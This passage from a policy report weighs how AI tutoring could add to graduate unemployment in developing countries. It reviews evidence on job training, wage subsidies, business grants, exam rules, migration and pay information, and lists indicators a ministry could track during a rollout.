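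The objection is weaker against an ordinary budget decision. Every government limits schooling because it cannot pay for everything, and a finance minister who funds clinics before tablets is not keeping anyone ignorant on purpose. Someone who cares only about consequences could also argue that some ignorance is better than a war, but would need good evidence that tutoring leads to war. The best evidence on schooling and violence, from Indonesia's primary schools, suggests the opposite.

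If Campante and Chor are right about elections, limiting tutoring where political risk is high would hold back children most in countries where people cannot vote the government out, and would help the worst rulers stay in power. The fall of a dictator is sometimes good for a country, but it can also lead to years of war, as protests did in Syria, so outsiders should not treat it lightly. A government that fears unrest among its graduates could reduce the danger by holding fair elections.

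Millican warns against using education simply as a security tool, partly because teachers need trust, which suffers when they are expected to watch their pupils. The same danger applies to AI tutors, which can record every question a pupil asks, and an autocrat might choose to give every pupil a tutor and read the transcripts.

### Choosing the level, subject and place

Starting with basic literacy and numeracy seems sensible, because it helps the most children and has the best evidence of making countries more peaceful. But in Sierra Leone and Nigeria the weaker pupils gained least, and a text chatbot is of little use to a child who cannot read. More than three-quarters of the low- and lower-middle-income economies that answered a World Bank survey said that AI's weakness in local languages was an important barrier to using it in public services. A programme for early readers would need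 to use speech, work in the languages children use at home and have a teacher nearby. A ministry that started with the pupils who are easiest for tutors to help would choose able secondary pupils, who are the most likely to become graduates.

Choosing subjects is harder, because a ministry has to guess what employers will want years later. English became a less safe choice for a country hoping to attract call centres once chatbots began answering customers. Training systems in poorer countries also tend to change slowly. A researcher's advice to teach "skills in demand" is therefore more useful for courses that last a few months than for teaching 14-year-olds. They probably do better with reading, mathematics and a widely spoken language, which are useful in many jobs.

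A ministry could also introduce tutors in some places first. Rural schools with few qualified teachers have the most to gain from a tutor, but they are also the ones without electricity. If tutors reach only the cities, they will give an advantage to pupils who live near the universities and ministries where graduates already compete. A government that pays for power and internet connections in rural schools would reduce that advantage, and nearby employers could use the electricity too.

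### What job programmes achieve and cost

Creating jobs is the obvious alternative to holding back education. Many governments respond to joblessness with training courses and help with job searches. *Job Training and Job Search Assistance Policies in Developing Countries* (Carranza and McKenzie, 2023) reviews trials of these programmes. The table combines the review's figures with those from a trial in Liberia and two that McKenzie helped to run, on job vouchers in Jordan and business grants in Nigeria. For Uganda and Liberia, the cost per extra worker is the cost per person divided by the effect.

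| Programme | People it served | Effect on work | Cost per extra worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocational training, nine trials | Mostly young or unemployed people | Up 2.3 percentage points | $17,000 to $60,000 |
| Vocational training by a charity, Uganda | Disadvantaged young people | Up 9 points | about $5,200 |
| Farm training, Liberia | Former fighters and other men affected by war | Up 11.8 points in farming | about $10,800 |
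| Job vouchers, Jordan | Women who had just finished community college | Up about 40 points while the vouchers lasted, then no clear effect | No lasting jobs |
| Business grants, Nigeria | Winners of a business-plan competition | About 7,000 more jobs after three years | about $8,500 |

With an effect of 2.3 percentage points, a programme has to train about 43 people for one more of them to have a job. A later review of more trials, cited by Carranza and McKenzie, found an average effect of 4 points, or one extra worker for every 25 people trained. Nearly all large government programmes had gains of 2 points or less. Small programmes run by charities did better, but their income gains were still small in absolute terms. The Ugandan programme cost 470 dollars a person and raised earnings by 6.10 dollars a month, so it would take more than six years for the extra earnings to cover the cost.

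These figures may still overstate the benefits of training, because some trained people take jobs that others would have had. Carranza and McKenzie think the main problem in many places is a shortage of firms with jobs to offer. In Jordan, employers took more than two weeks to fill only 6 percent of vacancies, so few of them were waiting for better-trained applicants.

Levy Yeyati et al. are more hopeful. They found significant positive effects from training, wage subsidies and support for self-employed people, especially when programmes followed up with each participant. McKenzie (2017), in *How Effective Are Active Labor Market Policies in Developing Countries*, had been sceptical about most such programmes. The reviewers disagree less about whether training can help than about how often its benefits justify the cost.

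Wage subsidies, in which the state pays part of a new worker's salary, suit graduates better in theory, because employers can try out untested people cheaply. The Jordanian vouchers are the best evidence here because they went to educated women. Firms hired many of them while the state was paying most of the wage, then let most of them go. In Mexico, a temporary subsidy did raise formal employment by getting young people to accept jobs that started on low pay but led to better pay later. It probably worked better there because good jobs existed and young people were passing them up out of impatience.

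Grants to firms act on the number of jobs more directly. The Nigerian competition gave about 1,200 winners roughly 50,000 dollars each to start or expand a business. At 8,500 dollars a job, closing a shortfall of 40,000 graduate jobs would cost 340 million dollars a year. The real cost would be higher, because not all of the Nigerian jobs were graduate jobs. Ordinary training would cost at least 680 million dollars a year for the same number of jobs, and a training programme could not find enough vacancies.

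Programmes that help jobseekers show employers their existing skills have done better than those that teach new ones. In Ethiopia, workshops that tested jobseekers, certified their skills and taught them how to present themselves to employers raised earnings by 25 percent four years later. IGC (2019), a brief from the International Growth Centre, a research organisation in London, puts the gains from information and certification at 10 to 30 percent of earnings. A cheap, trustworthy test could also show employers what pupils have learned from an AI tutor, which a school certificate may not show.

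Certification did not raise employment in Jordan. Carranza and McKenzie report that many of the unemployed there were holding out for jobs with particular conditions or status. Certificates help people whom employers have overlooked, but they do little for someone who would turn down the job.

### Jobs for people who might fight

Blattman and Annan (2016), in *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion*, tested whether better work kept men from fighting, whereas most job programmes measure only employment and pay. They studied 1,123 Liberian men, over 70 percent of them former fighters, in areas where the state had little control and many people made a living from illegal mining, logging and rubber tapping. A lottery offered 640 of the men three to four months of residential farm training with counselling and literacy lessons, followed by tools worth about 125 dollars. The programme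 cost about 1,275 dollars per person.

Fourteen months later, the men the lottery had selected spent about three hours a week less on illegal mining and similar work, a drop of 18 percent. War had broken out in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire after a disputed election, and recruiters were looking for Liberian mercenaries. The trained men took part in about 20 percent fewer recruitment activities, such as meeting a recruiter, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Employment on High-Risk Men in Liberia*. They were 40 percent less likely to say they would go and fight for 1,000 dollars.

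A supply problem accidentally created a test of why this happened. About a third of the men did not receive all their tools, and the programme promised them cash later instead. These men cut their hours in illegal work by 32 percent, compared with 15 percent for the others, and took less part in mercenary recruitment. Neither group's attitudes to violence or democracy changed. This is good evidence for the opportunity-cost account, since the men who were promised cash probably stayed at home so that they would not be away when it came.

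The men had about six years of schooling on average, so the trial is weak evidence about graduates. An unemployed law graduate is not waiting for farm work, and a protest in the capital takes only a day. Few of the men took part in recruitment, and the comparison group averaged about one of the twelve activities, so the absolute change was small. Millican also cites work by the aid organisation Mercy Corps. It found that young people's support for political violence did not fall when skills training improved their employment, but did fall when they became more optimistic about their economic prospects. If that holds for graduates, a government would need to convince them that better jobs are coming, and would be in trouble if the jobs did not come.

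### Changing how governments hire

A government can also try to shorten the queue for its own posts by changing how it recruits. Egypt tried guaranteeing every graduate a job but could not afford it. Cutting recruitment alone can make the queue worse. The Indian state of Tamil Nadu froze most of its hiring between 2001 and 2006, which made the remaining posts harder to win. *The Long-Run Costs of Highly Competitive Exams for Government Jobs* (Mangal, 2022) found that male graduates then spent less time in work, most likely because they were studying longer for the exams. The same might happen if a ministry stopped hiring clerks because AI could do their work. According to the World Bank, generative AI can do more of the tasks in public administration than in other sectors, particularly in poorer countries.

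The economist Karthik Muralidharan argues in Business Today's *Govt's high salaries are fuelling unemployment, no money to hire more* (2025) that India pays its officials too much to hire enough of them. Muralidharan says these jobs attract about 100 times as many applicants as they should, which makes hiring so difficult that governments do it only once every few years. Muralidharan would hire more people at lower pay, and cites a study in Tamil Nadu in which extra childcare workers earning 4,000 to 5,000 rupees a month improved children's learning and reduced malnutrition.

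Lower pay would let a government create more posts from the same budget, but it might not shorten the queue much. Judging by how long 147 candidates for civil service exams in the Indian city of Pune were willing to study, salary made up at most a third of a government job's value to them. The rest came from things like security and status. Most graduates are also queuing for jobs that pay more than 5,000 rupees a month.

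Changing the exam rules might be cheaper. Suppose 100,000 graduates a year start competing for 1,000 posts, and those who fail keep trying for four years. About 400,000 people are then studying for the exam at any time. Limiting attempts to two years would halve that number and still fill the 1,000 posts, and the other 200,000 people could be working. Deccan Chronicle's *How India's Exam Crisis Is Really A Jobs Crisis* points out that better-off families can pay for coaching and repeated attempts. A limit could therefore also make the contest fairer, but it would be unpopular with people who have already spent years studying. In 2024, after protests, Bangladesh's interim government raised the age limit for government jobs from 30 to 32.

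A government could also make the years of study useful to candidates who fail. *Implications of Public Sector Hiring Structures on Private Sector Labor Markets*, an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, reports that fewer than one in a hundred candidates in India succeed. It describes an experiment in which recruiters at a large staffing firm rate the CVs of people who have spent years preparing. If private employers value a good exam score, publishing the scores would help hundreds of thousands of people at almost no cost. The scores would be more useful if the exams tested general skills such as writing and mathematics rather than memorised facts.

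### Migration, remote work and new growth

Some graduates could find work abroad. Moving can raise their pay a great deal, judging by the gap between what Egyptians earn at home and in the United States, and people who leave no longer compete for jobs at home. But migration can also increase the supply of graduates. When the United States admitted more foreign nurses in the early 2000s, so many young Filipinos trained in the hope of leaving that the Philippines licensed about nine additional nurses for each one who emigrated, according to the economists Paolo Abarcar and Caroline Theoharides. The extra nurses helped Filipino patients only where hospitals could afford to hire them. When the United States later cut the number of visas, many were left without nursing jobs.

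Remote work needs no visa, and governments can support it by providing reliable electricity, internet connections and easy ways to receive foreign payments. However, AI can often do this work too. Government job websites have not helped much. Carranza and McKenzie found that Ghana's official one advertised only 60 jobs in March 2023, in a country of more than 32 million people. In four out of five trials, encouraging people to use an online job platform made them no more likely to find work, and sometimes made them less likely to.

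In the long run, most of the jobs will have to come from growth. The economists Dani Rodrik and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2024 that factories now employ too few people to do for today's poor countries what they did for South Korea and China. They recommend that governments invest in renewable energy and in raising productivity in the services that already employ most people, such as shops, restaurants, transport and care. Governments would need to work with particular firms and cities and drop whatever fails, since no method is proven.

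That strategy fits what AI seems to do best, helping less experienced workers. It would create fewer graduate jobs than a boom in finance or software, though growing firms do need managers, accountants and technicians. It could therefore help most young people a lot and still leave many graduates disappointed. No country has yet grown rich this way, so it cannot be judged by its results, as China's approach can.

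### Telling students what graduates earn

If disappointment is part of the danger, governments can reduce it by telling people what to expect. Cox's experiment in Chile gave students the facts about graduate pay when they were about to finish their studies. The same figures would be more useful at 17, when students can still choose a different course.

Young people in other countries overestimate their prospects too. *How do Beliefs and Preferences over Jobs Affect Enrollment in Vocational Training*, by Bhatiya, Chakravorty and colleagues, studied rural candidates for a government training scheme in the Indian state of Bihar. They expected 55 percent of the resulting jobs to be in their home state, but only 20 percent were. They also expected to earn about 9,800 rupees a month, but the average was about 8,300. Giving some of them the real figures corrected their beliefs. The IGC's *Informing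 youth about job opportunities to make training programmes more effective* reports that in an experiment in Bihar and neighbouring Jharkhand, better information about the jobs on offer made trainees more likely to stay in those jobs.

The message can come from people who have been through it. Vocational students in Uganda overestimated their starting pay but underestimated how fast it would rise with experience. Mentors who had finished the same course some years earlier told them about both starting pay and pay growth. The students then became willing to accept lower pay, turned down fewer offers and earned 18 percent more a year later. Telling them only about low starting pay might have discouraged them.

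An AI tutor could pass on this kind of information at almost no extra cost. In Chile, a chatbot that advised students on their university applications helped 44 percent more of them go to college, the World Bank reports. A chatbot designed to get more people into university will add to the number of graduates, but one that also gives the pay and employment rate for each course might steer students towards better choices. To provide those figures, a government has to match its university records with tax or social security records and publish the results for every course, including results that its own universities would rather not advertise. In countries where most people work informally, tax records miss many graduates, so the government would have to survey graduates as well.

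### What a ministry could track

None of the indicators below has a known danger level, so a ministry should measure them before a rollout and watch how they change.

| Indicator | Sign of trouble | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment by level of schooling and age, especially at 25 to 29 | Graduates still looking for work in their late twenties | Slow the growth of university places and support firms that hire |
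| Share of graduates in jobs that do not need a degree, and their pay | Pay falls as the number of graduates rises | Publish results by course and shift funding |
| Time employers take to fill graduate jobs | Most vacancies fill within days | Put money into job creation instead of more training |
| Lowest pay that graduates say they would accept | Well above what employers offer | Tell students about real pay, earlier |
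| Applicants per government post, and years spent trying | Both rise | Hold exams on a regular timetable and limit attempts |
| Qualified applicants whom universities turn away | Numbers jump after tutoring spreads | Decide on places early and check that access to tutors is fair |
| Scores on tests taken without AI, six and twelve months later | Gains fade, or go mainly to richer pupils | Change the tutoring programme before expanding it |

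The overall youth unemployment rate doesn't show why graduates are out of work, so governments also need data on graduate unemployment, how long vacancies take to fill, and whether graduates accept the pay on offer. If many graduates are unemployed and employers take months to fill vacancies, the graduates probably lack the right skills. If vacancies fill in days, there are too few jobs, and better tutoring will not solve that. If vacancies stay open because graduates refuse the pay, information about typical pay might help.

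A ministry would need to survey the same graduates repeatedly to learn how many of them never find suitable work. It would also need a statistics office that publishes bad news, which is difficult in some of the countries most at risk. China, for example, stopped publishing its youth unemployment rate in 2023. The ministry should not collect pupils' political opinions or their conversations with the tutor, because pupils who think the state is reading their questions will stop asking some of them.

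Few countries can give every school an AI tutor in the same year, so a government could use a lottery to decide which schools go first. That would be fair to the schools and would let researchers compare pupils who had the tutor early with similar pupils who had it late. Researchers could follow both groups into their twenties to find out whether tutoring led to degrees, jobs or protest. The earlier group's advantage would disappear once every school had a tutor, so the first and last schools would need to start at least two or three years apart.
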